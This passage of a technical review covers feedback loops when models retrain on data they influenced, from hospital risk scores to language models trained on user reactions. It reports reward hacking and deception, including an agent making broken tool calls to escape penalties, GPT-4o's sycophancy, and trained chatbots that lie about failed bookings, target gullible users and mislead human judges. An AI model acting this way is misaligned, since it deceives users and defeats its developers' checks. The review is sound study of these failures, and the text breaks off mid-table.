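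A hospital with good treatment logs can instead drop only the patients whom staff treated because of the model. In the example, this gives the right answer if staff chose patients without regard to risk, but half the right answer if they treated the sickest. Vaid and colleagues tried a similar correction, and another that marked the affected patients. The corrections mostly restored one accuracy measure for the retrained model but not its specificity. They did not noticeably help the model for linked outcomes when intervention rates were high. Dropping patients also removes bad outcomes from the training data, where they are often already scarce.

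Without logs, statistical methods offer little help in finding the changed records. In a 2022 study, Adam and colleagues tested three such methods, and none did better than chance on a set of credit records. They suggest choosing a random sample of patients and asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see the model's prediction, leaving out cases where the prediction seems unreliable.

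### Weighting the untreated patients

Inverse probability weighting, which Stripe used on the payments it let through, makes each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who received treatment. If $e_i$ is patient $i$'s propensity for treatment and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of events without treatment is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{untreated}} \frac{y_i}{1 - e_i}$$

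In the example, each patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated patient counts as 1/0.2, or five, patients. The 20 untreated patients had 12 events, and multiplying 12 by 5 recovers the original 60 events.

So far, weighting gives the same answer as dropping the treated patients. It does better when staff treat sicker patients more often and the records show who was sicker. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients have an 80% risk and the other 50 have a 40% risk, and staff treat 45 of the first group and 35 of the second.

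| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Untreated | 5 | 15 |
| Events among the untreated | 4 | 6 |
| Weight for each | 10 | 3.33 |
| Estimated events without treatment | 40 | 20 |

The two groups again add up to 60. Counting each of the ten events as five would have given only 50, because the untreated patients were healthier than average.

Weighting works only if the records fully explain why staff treated some patients and not others, so it can't allow for a nurse's unrecorded worry about someone who looked grey. When staff treat the sickest patients for unrecorded reasons, as in the last column of the earlier table, only 6 of the 20 untreated patients deteriorate. Weighting scales those 6 up to 30, and the hospital switches off an alarm it needs.

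A hospital can at least check how much its assumption about the treated patients matters. If they would have been twice as likely to deteriorate without treatment as the untreated patients, with a risk of 60% rather than 30%, the overall estimate rises from 30% to 54%, above the hospital's 50% alarm threshold. The calculation can't establish which assumption is true, but it shows that the decision depends on the treated patients' risk without treatment, which nobody measured.

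Weighting also becomes less reliable as staff treat more of the flagged patients, and it fails when they treat almost all of them. If staff treat 98 of the 100, each of the other two counts as 50 patients. With a true risk of 60%, there is a 16% chance that neither deteriorates and the estimate is zero, a 48% chance that it is 50%, and a 36% chance that it is 100%. If staff treat everyone, there is no estimate. Capping the weights would make the estimates steadier, but some untreated patients would then represent too few of the treated ones. Even with 20 untreated patients, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so a hospital would need to combine many batches of 100.

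The propensities also change. *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* points out that untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risk, and that clinicians' trust in a model varies over time. A hospital that estimated its propensities in the first year would have to re-estimate them once staff had learned to trust or ignore the alarm.

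This method estimates the risk if nobody received the treatment. A held-out group shows the risk under ordinary care, so the two methods can give different answers even when both work perfectly.

### Treatment as an input

Alternatively, the hospital can keep the treated patients in the data and add treatment to the model's inputs. The model then learns that 30% of treated patients deteriorated (24 of 80), compared with 60% of untreated ones (12 of 20). For a new patient, the hospital sets the treatment input to "untreated", and the model predicts a 60% risk of deterioration. Balcarcel and colleagues describe this approach as prediction under intervention.

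This method makes better use of the data than weighting does, because it uses treated patients as well to estimate how age or a blood test result relates to risk. But it also needs a complete record of why staff treated some patients and not others. When staff treat the sickest patients for reasons they don't record, 27 of the 80 treated patients deteriorate (34%), compared with 6 of the 20 untreated (30%). The model would then estimate that an effective treatment slightly increases risk.

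A shortage of untreated patients is also easier to miss with a model that takes treatment as an input than with weighting. In weighting, the shortage produces extremely large weights, which should alert the analyst. The model will still give a plausible number for an untreated high-risk patient, even if its training data included none, by extrapolating from patients at lower risk.

Vaid and colleagues tried a simpler method, adding an input that marked patients for whom staff had followed a prediction. The retrained models relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients, probably because the marked patients in the simulation were those whose deaths the model had averted, so the mark almost guaranteed survival. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* also warns that including interventions in a model can introduce bias. Like the order for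 a lactate test, a treatment is also a sign that a doctor is worried, so the hospital needs to set the input to "untreated" when it asks for the prediction.

The same model can also predict the outcome both with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, it would predict a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for the others. The hospital would see that it was treating the wrong group. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models when the aim is to improve treatment decisions. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the ideal training data come from randomised trials, which few hospitals can run for every model.

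### Recalibration

A more cautious update keeps the model's ranking of patients and adjusts only its probabilities. The usual method fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + c\,\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

Recalibrating on exposed records repeats the original mistake, even though it changes so little of the model. The predicted risk for the 100 flagged patients would fall from 60% to 36%, and the alarm would switch off, as it did after full retraining.

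Recalibration is much more useful with clean data, because it estimates only two numbers and so needs far fewer cases than retraining a whole model. A held-out group with 86 events is too small to retrain a model with dozens of inputs but may be large enough to recalibrate one. A hospital could also recalibrate to an estimate obtained by weighting.

Recalibration assumes that the model's old ranking of patients by risk still holds. Suppose the model gives two equally large groups of patients a risk of 60%, and a new drug then halves the risk for one group. Even with records the model hadn't changed, recalibration would give everyone the average risk, 45%. An alarm set to go off at 50% would then miss the half of patients whose risk is still 60%.

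Recalibration can also erase evidence that care has improved. Davis and colleagues followed a Vanderbilt model that predicts readmissions and is intended for judging the quality of care. In the last year of their data, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the predictions. They note that this could mean either better care or worse calibration. Recalibrating the model to the new figures would remove the gap in either case.

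### Leaving the model alone

A hospital can also decide not to retrain. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, one model was trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. Over the following two decades, it did better than a model updated on contaminated records but much worse than one updated on clean records.

The US veterans' health service uses a score called CAN to predict hospitalisation or death. Researchers who tested the score reported in HMP Global Learning Network that, as the model aged over five years, the share of flagged veterans who went on to be hospitalised or die fell by 4%. This meant about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. However, doctors use the score to decide who gets extra care. If that care kept some veterans out of hospital, the score was right to flag them, even though they were counted as false positives.

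A self-negating loop can also make a model appear outdated. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which successful treatments prompted by a model's warnings substantially lowered its measured AUC, although the model had not changed. A hospital that mistook this drop for a real decline might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

Many hospitals may not know whether their models have become less accurate since they were deployed. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review, found that 66% of the studies done after a sepsis model went live did not report how accurate the model was in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines.

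### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mostly on whether the hospital has clean outcomes, and then on how well it has recorded its treatments.

1. Test the current model on held-out cases, if there are any. If it still predicts them well, keep it, even if it looks wrong on exposed records.
2. If it does badly on the held-out cases, retrain on them. If there are too few for that, use them to recalibrate, after checking that the ranking still holds.
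3. If there are no held-out cases, look at the treatment records. Where staff logged whom they treated and why, and left some patients untreated at every level of risk, estimate the untreated outcome both by weighting and by making treatment an input. A large disagreement between the two is a reason not to retrain. Agreement is weaker evidence, since an unrecorded reason for treatment would mislead both.
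4. If staff treat nearly every flagged patient, or their reasons are missing, don't retrain on those patients' outcomes. Keep the old model for them and start a held-out group, or randomise near the threshold where that is ethical. If the old model is too inaccurate to keep, switching it off for a while will at least produce cleaner records.
5. Drop records only if those from before deployment still describe high-risk patients well. In that case drop all the flagged patients, not just those with one kind of outcome.

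Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it. A hospital can do this with records from before deployment, whose true outcomes it knows. It would change some outcomes at the rate it thinks its alarms change them, apply the correction, retrain, and compare the new model's predictions with the original outcomes. The comparison should cover calibration as well as AUC, because a correction that raises a 60% risk to 100% could pass on AUC alone.

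## Language models that learn from users' reactions and from generated text

A hospital model changes its later data mostly through what staff do for patients, but a language model's outputs can feed back into training more directly. Its developer can turn users' reactions into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. Text the model wrote can also end up in the data that later models learn to imitate.

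### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent, Composer, that reads and changes a programmer's files. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. By 2026 Cursor was also training Composer on its customers' real sessions. The reason, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

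Each training cycle has five steps.

1. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from sessions with the current version and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers.
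5. If its scores have not dropped significantly, Cursor releases it and starts collecting again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, and the model in training is nearly always the one that produced the sessions. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. Meta trained one copy on conversations from the latest version and another on conversations from earlier versions. In a live test, active users engaged 10.6% more with the copy trained on recent conversations. In the hospital simulations, old records diluted the contaminated ones. A developer who trains only on the latest sessions loses that protection, because all of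 those records were exposed to the model's outputs.

Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. But the reward depends partly on edits, so the improvement in edits is not independent evidence that the model became more useful.

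### Broken commands and too many questions

Composer makes tool calls, which are commands such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an attempt with an invalid call could never receive a negative reward.

The habit of making broken calls probably grew because training made other responses less likely, which can happen without anyone rewarding the broken calls. Training lowers the probability of responses that score badly. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the others become more likely, including any that training never scores.

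The failure is contamination through selection, because the model's output determined which cases entered the data. Suppose Composer fails 30 tasks in 100 and makes a broken call on 20 of those 30. If the tasks with broken calls are left out, the training data will contain 80 tasks, 10 of them failures. The recorded failure rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, although users are no better off. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

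Later versions needed a more precise correction, because one wrong tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole session. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint made the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. Cursor then trained the model, for that turn only, towards those probabilities without the hint.

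In its other failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the rate of editing fell. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. These sessions stayed in the training data, but the questions had changed the behaviour that the reward measured, because users were answering them instead of keeping or rejecting code.

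Cursor could not simply penalise questions, because asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Under a rule that gives +1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, asking scores higher on average only when an edit is more likely to be bad than good, so the decline in editing would stop by itself. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in their reward, which they do not describe, meant the incentive never reversed. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

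This failure also shows why the share of edits that users keep can mislead. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% of those on 20 hard ones. If Composer makes one edit per task, users keep 80 of 100. If it asks questions instead of editing on the hard tasks, they keep 72 of 80, so the share rises from 80% to 90% even though users get eight fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether Composer was avoiding edits during the A/B tests, so it would help to know how many edits each version made.

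Simulated training produces unwanted habits too. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a model that began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal tool. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards to counter them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem did not depend on missing data.

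OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical case, the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If the primary signal has only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though both signals still give the same scores.

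Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

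The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests shared a weakness with the reward. They used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

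How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither statement reports a test of the update with only the thumbs reward removed, which would have been the most direct evidence.

### Biased ratings and ratings the model has changed

Users' approval can mislead training for two reasons. The ratings may be biased, because people prefer agreeable answers whichever model writes them. The model may also have learned to change what the ratings mean, for example by hiding mistakes so that people approve of bad work.

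Feedback contamination is only the change that a model's outputs cause in users' ratings. A fixed preference for flattery is part of the stable signal, so retraining that converged as Hardt describes would converge on flattery. Collecting ratings from people who use a different model would not remove this bias either, because they would have the same preference. The developer needs a different measure of quality, such as whether an answer is true.

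More training can turn a small bias into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and then scores the language model's answers. The paper defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, but the share is two-thirds among the top-scoring tenth. If training selects the highest-scoring of every ten answers, about 60% of the selected answers will be sycophantic. If it selects the highest-scoring of every 50, about 67% will be. The share rises because training selects more heavily from the highest-scoring answers, where the bias is strongest, even though people's preferences have not changed.

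In experiments reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), models trained on conversations that biased users had rated highly were dishonest more often than models trained on the choices of normal users. Selecting the conversations that biased users liked was enough to cause this difference, without any deliberately malicious examples in the training data.

A live test at Meta falls between bias and contamination. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They trained versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight, a small weight or a larger one. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

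| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user typed gibberish.

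However, the goodbyes account for little of the 28% increase. Their share rose by about two percentage points, so if each still received twice the average number of hearts, they added about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts were also rare, at roughly 1,000 per million messages before the change and 1,280 after it.

The link between goodbyes and hearts existed before training, so it began as a bias. Once the model ends conversations by itself, a goodbye no longer indicates that the user was finished and satisfied. A reward model trained on these new conversations would learn from contaminated data. Han and colleagues did not run this second round of training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

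### Experiments on training for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran repeated rounds of training with simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on its best- and worst-rated conversations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training initially kept it from most harmful behaviour.

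| Situation | What the model learned to do | Why the ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | Users already liked agreement |
| Talk about personal problems | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that the user was drawn to | Some users already liked encouragement |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of booking | Users did not know about the failure |
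| Advice on trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it | Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly |

In the first two situations, booking and advice, the model raised its ratings by changing what users knew or did. This biased the ratings, which no longer measured the same thing. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice situation is unrealistic.

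They also tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers. In the conversations about personal problems, they made 2% of users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and to encourage only them, while giving the others suitable advice.

This harm would not show up in average approval. If the harmful answers raised approval among the 2% from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test prompts lacked the cues that set off the behaviour.

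The usual safeguards had mixed effects. Adding general safety data improved some safety scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking situation, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to recognise as harmful.

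These experiments show that ordinary training can produce such strategies, but they don't show how often this happens in real products. The simulated users may reward manipulation more readily than people would. The models were also small; the largest had 27 billion parameters.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which real people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The researchers compared these judgements with the right answers for the model before and after RLHF. People's approval became a less accurate guide to correctness after the training, although nobody had told the model to mislead them. This is the clearest sign that the feedback signal changed, because a fixed bias would have made people equally wrong about both versions of the model.

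### Using reactions more cautiously

Nie and colleagues at Meta decided that models predicting thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but react to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. Some kinds of conversation get far more positive ratings than others, so the model can predict ratings well from the topic, regardless of the answer's quality.

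One of their updates, version 12, was overtrained on a reward model. On prompts from real users, its responses scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but on internal prompts they did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep a new version's win rate on the reward model below 65%, a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases.

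They now use trained annotators' preferences as the main reward, and use predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats only to help rank candidate responses for the training set. This gives users' reactions less influence. However, their overall aim is still engagement, and a model can hold people's attention without being good for them.

Changing the reward does not remove all feedback contamination. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the prompts contained earlier conversations and the model copied their style. Outputs had entered the database directly, so the remedy was to clean the prompts as well as the reward.

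*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of one reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour produced a higher score and reward or penalise each one separately. For example, if users give more hearts but have fewer follow-up conversations, the developer can penalise premature endings. This works only if the developer includes a behaviour that reveals the harm.

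### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempt to exploit the reward helps expose the problem, much as a bug report would.

This is plausible for code, because a program that does not run usually annoys its user within minutes. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) offers some support from video recommendation. Training on real feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model's predictions. The difference is small, though, and watch time is itself a form of user feedback, so the result does not show that people were better off.

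Jackson and colleagues say that increasing the reward improves the model if the reward truly captures what users want. Their argument fails in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI's reward did not meet that condition. Real users tried the update before its release, and their reactions were one reason OpenAI released it. But a user who receives flattery may enjoy it and never learn that an honest answer would have been different.

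Users did help expose the problem within days of the full release, through feedback that OpenAI reviewed as it monitored early use. So the same users can reveal a failure in one form of feedback and hide it in another. At Cursor, the excess questions were going to real users, but the company caught them by monitoring the editing rate.

Real users are therefore most useful as a check when they can see the result before they give feedback, and when the people affected are common enough to show up in the data. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between replies. Jackson and colleagues think this will make feedback rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. It will also leave more work that users never inspect.

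### When generated text replaces real text

Generated text can contaminate training even if no one rates it. Shumailov and co-authors (2024) trained a series of models, each on the previous model's output, and found that the models deteriorated, a result known as model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes two stages of collapse. First, errors accumulate and move the model away from the original data. Later, rare items disappear permanently.

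Rare items disappear because every sample is finite. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the word. If it does, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its sample will never write the word, and a later model trained only on that output cannot learn it.

Keeping the real text prevents this permanent loss and also limits how much errors accumulate. The second effect is easy to calculate for a model that learns only the average length of a sentence. The model estimates this from one batch of human text, then writes a batch of the same size for the next model to learn from. The table gives each model's expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's, assuming that generated sentences vary in length as much as human ones.

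| Training data | 1 batch | 10 batches | 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| First human batch and all generated batches | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same, but half of each new batch is human | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Human batches only | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When each batch of data replaces the last, every model adds a new sampling error to those carried over from earlier models. When batches accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its sampling error counts for a tenth as much and its squared error for a hundredth. The total squared error, relative to that of the first batch, is $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, which never exceeds 1.65. Gerstgrasser and co-authors (2024) argued that collapse is avoidable because developers usually add new data to the old data instead of discarding it.

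### Why researchers still disagree about collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data and that accumulating real data can reduce it. But it also says that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) likewise cites work guaranteeing stability when enough of the data is clean, and a later result in which collapse persists when clean and generated data are mixed.

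Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the second row of the table, the error never reaches 1.65, so by one definition the model has not collapsed. But the model is slightly worse after 100 batches than after the first, while 100 batches of human data would have cut its error by 99%. A researcher who expects more data to produce a better model could reasonably call this collapse.

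The experiments also differ in what they hold constant. *SIGMA* (2026) keeps the size of the training set fixed, so adding generated text means removing real text. This design cannot separate the harm done by generated text from the harm done by losing real text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) lets the data grow over six stages and adds new real text each time, while the real share falls from 100% to 15%. This is closer to the web, where people continue to write but models write more. *SIGMA* also distinguishes between restarting each generation from the same base model and continuing with the previous generation's weights. Continuing with the previous weights allows errors to build up in the model as well as in the data.

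Hardt's 2026 analysis covers fresh mixtures and accumulated data, but assumes unlimited samples and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output does not change. Collapse in real systems must therefore come from finite samples, imperfect training or the way people select outputs.

If a fixed share of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by that share every round. With 20% fresh text, it takes 11 rounds to close nine-tenths of the original gap. The gap can still close if the share falls over time, as long as it falls slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually close the whole gap, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently.

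Keeping all the old generated text makes this correction much slower. If each round adds 20% human and 80% generated text to a growing pool, removing nine-tenths of the original error takes on the order of 100,000 rounds. Hardt's result concerns errors already in the first model, so it does not contradict the case for accumulation, which protects a model that started with good human data from new sampling errors. But if the first model was badly wrong, the old generated text preserves its mistakes, and the developer would do better to discard that text and keep the human text.

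### How small biases grow

How a model chooses its outputs also affects the loop. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs that don't show whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of the women are nurses, a model that always picks the more likely label will call them all nurses. People post the labelled photos, and the next training set contains a higher share of nurses. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses will make more mistakes but leave the share unchanged.

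Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this growth for models that train on an accumulating dataset. If each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model, and training on any dataset adds at most $\delta$ to its bias, the total added bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is five times the bias added by a single model if the model labels 80% of new examples, and twice that bias if it labels half. The proof assumes that the model's outputs do not change which photos people take and that $\delta$ does not increase as the dataset grows.

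Bias grew by very different amounts across their experiments. In a set of images where half showed dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images. Accuracy improved over the same period because the dataset was growing, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed the extra bias.

A model that labelled people and activities was much less stable. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and to 95% when it labelled half. The initial bias was so large that the formula gave a limit above 100%, which was no use.

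Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained the small language model GPT-2, with the model writing 80% of each round's new examples. They compared nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more likely words, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per passage, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search result exceeded the predicted limit, so the assumption about $\delta$ had failed.

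A bias can also grow in a direction that people may welcome, such as toward less toxic text. The human text was toxic 23% of the time, and the first model's text was toxic 14.5% of the time. With beam search, the figure fell to 11.5% after the 13 rounds, so the later models had moved further from the human data.

The researchers reduced the repetition by deliberately overfitting the model, so that its outputs resembled individual training examples more closely. The average number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599, which is too high for most uses. Random sampling preserves variety with less loss of quality, though it will sometimes choose a worse answer.

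People also select outputs when they decide what to publish. If they post the answers they like and delete the rest, a preference for flattery could enter the training data without any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Sampling outputs at random would not prevent this, because people would still choose which ones to post.

### Labels and detectors

The most direct protection is to record where text came from. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking the company's online translations because they worried that its translation model was training on them. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets the company recognise its own translations later and leave them out of the next training set.

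A watermark identifies text only from companies that use it and let others check for it. Editing, paraphrasing or translating the text may remove the watermark. Like HL7's label for health records, a watermark also misses text that AI has influenced but not written, such as an article whose author asked a chatbot what to say.

Without labels showing which text was generated by a model, a developer has to guess from the text itself. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies describe how model collapse happens but offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Collapse removes rare items first, so the paper proposes looking for changes in how often they appear instead of relying on averages.

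Even a good detector misses some generated text and removes some human text. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 web pages are generated, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the human pages. Filtering removes 2,250 generated pages and 375 human ones, and generated pages then make up about 3% of what remains. The detector might catch only half of the generated pages if people have edited them or a newer model wrote them, in which case they would make up about 15%.

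A detector's errors are unlikely to be random. One that flags text for lacking rare words may remove plain or formulaic human writing, which changes the real data the filter was supposed to protect. It also cannot distinguish one model's text from another's unless the models have recognisable styles, so it cannot measure feedback contamination from a particular model.

Text collected before the model's release is free of its influence but doesn't cover later events. A developer who needs current text can store each document with its source and collection date, log the model's outputs for comparison, and commission some new writing from people who agree not to use a model. Checking whether they complied would be difficult because the available detectors would have the same weaknesses.

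## Monitoring that can tell contamination from real change

An operator who keeps updating a model needs to notice when its predictions go wrong and find out why. Ordinary monitoring can show that something has changed, but it rarely shows whether the model caused the change. Feedback can also make a good model look bad and a harmful one look good.

### Accuracy checks that point the wrong way

In the example of 100 flagged patients, treatment makes the model's positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that come true) appear to fall from 60% to 36%. A manager who saw only that figure might switch off a useful alarm. Feng and colleagues point out that when clinicians mostly treat high-risk patients, the negative predictive value (the share of reassuring predictions that come true) tends to look too high, which can hide cases the model missed.

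Self-fulfilling loops cause the opposite mistake by making a harmful model look accurate, as in the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues. The simulations in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* included DDM, a common detector that raises an alarm when a model's error rate rises. DDM missed the model-caused drift in every scenario because the feedback made cases easier to predict and could even lower the error rate.

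A model that is accurate for current users may also be inaccurate for other people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect both an app's existing users and the people who might join. In the worst case, existing users do what the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. A company that tested the model only on existing users would think it was accurate.

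### What a drift alarm leaves out

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so many operators monitor the model's inputs or predictions instead. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that this assumes a shift in the inputs is a sign of worse performance. But a hospital may start admitting older patients without its model becoming less accurate. And if follow-up appointments prevent readmissions, the model's inputs can look the same while the link between inputs and outcomes changes. Fybish and Susnjak call this concept shift, and monitoring only the inputs cannot detect it.

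Data quality alerts have a similar weakness. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they mostly do not show whether a problem affects the model. The paper proposes reproducing a suspected change on reference data and checking how it affects the model's performance.

The result also depends on which periods the operator compares. Suppose the average of some input rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 days. The first 50 days average 2.5 and the last 50 average 7.5, a difference of 5. Comparing the last ten days with the ten before them gives a difference of only 1. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that a drift alarm shows at best that the chosen periods differ, and that operators can seldom check whether a real change caused it.

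They also question the usual evidence that detectors work, which is that models predict better with them. Frequent alarms make the model retrain often, and recent data help whether or not anything has changed. On a standard set of electricity data, a simple model was right 76.3% of the time on its own and about 82% with either of two popular detectors, while repeating the last outcome was right 84.8% of the time.

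*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers judge detectors by their speed and false alarms, assuming that an alarm will trigger retraining. Retraining by default is risky when the latest records are contaminated. If the hospital's detector reacted to the fall from 60% to 36%, automatic retraining would switch off the model's alarm, which had caused the fall.

### Choosing what to watch

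Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining accuracy separately for each treatment. For their readmission model, the hospital would ask how often the predictions would come true if every patient got a follow-up appointment, and how often if nobody did. The answers don't depend on whom the staff choose to treat, so they change only if the patients or the model change. They are hard to estimate, though, because each patient receives only one of the two options.

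They compare three quantities a hospital could watch.

| What the hospital watches | What triggers an alarm | What it needs if staff choose the treatment |
|---|---|---|
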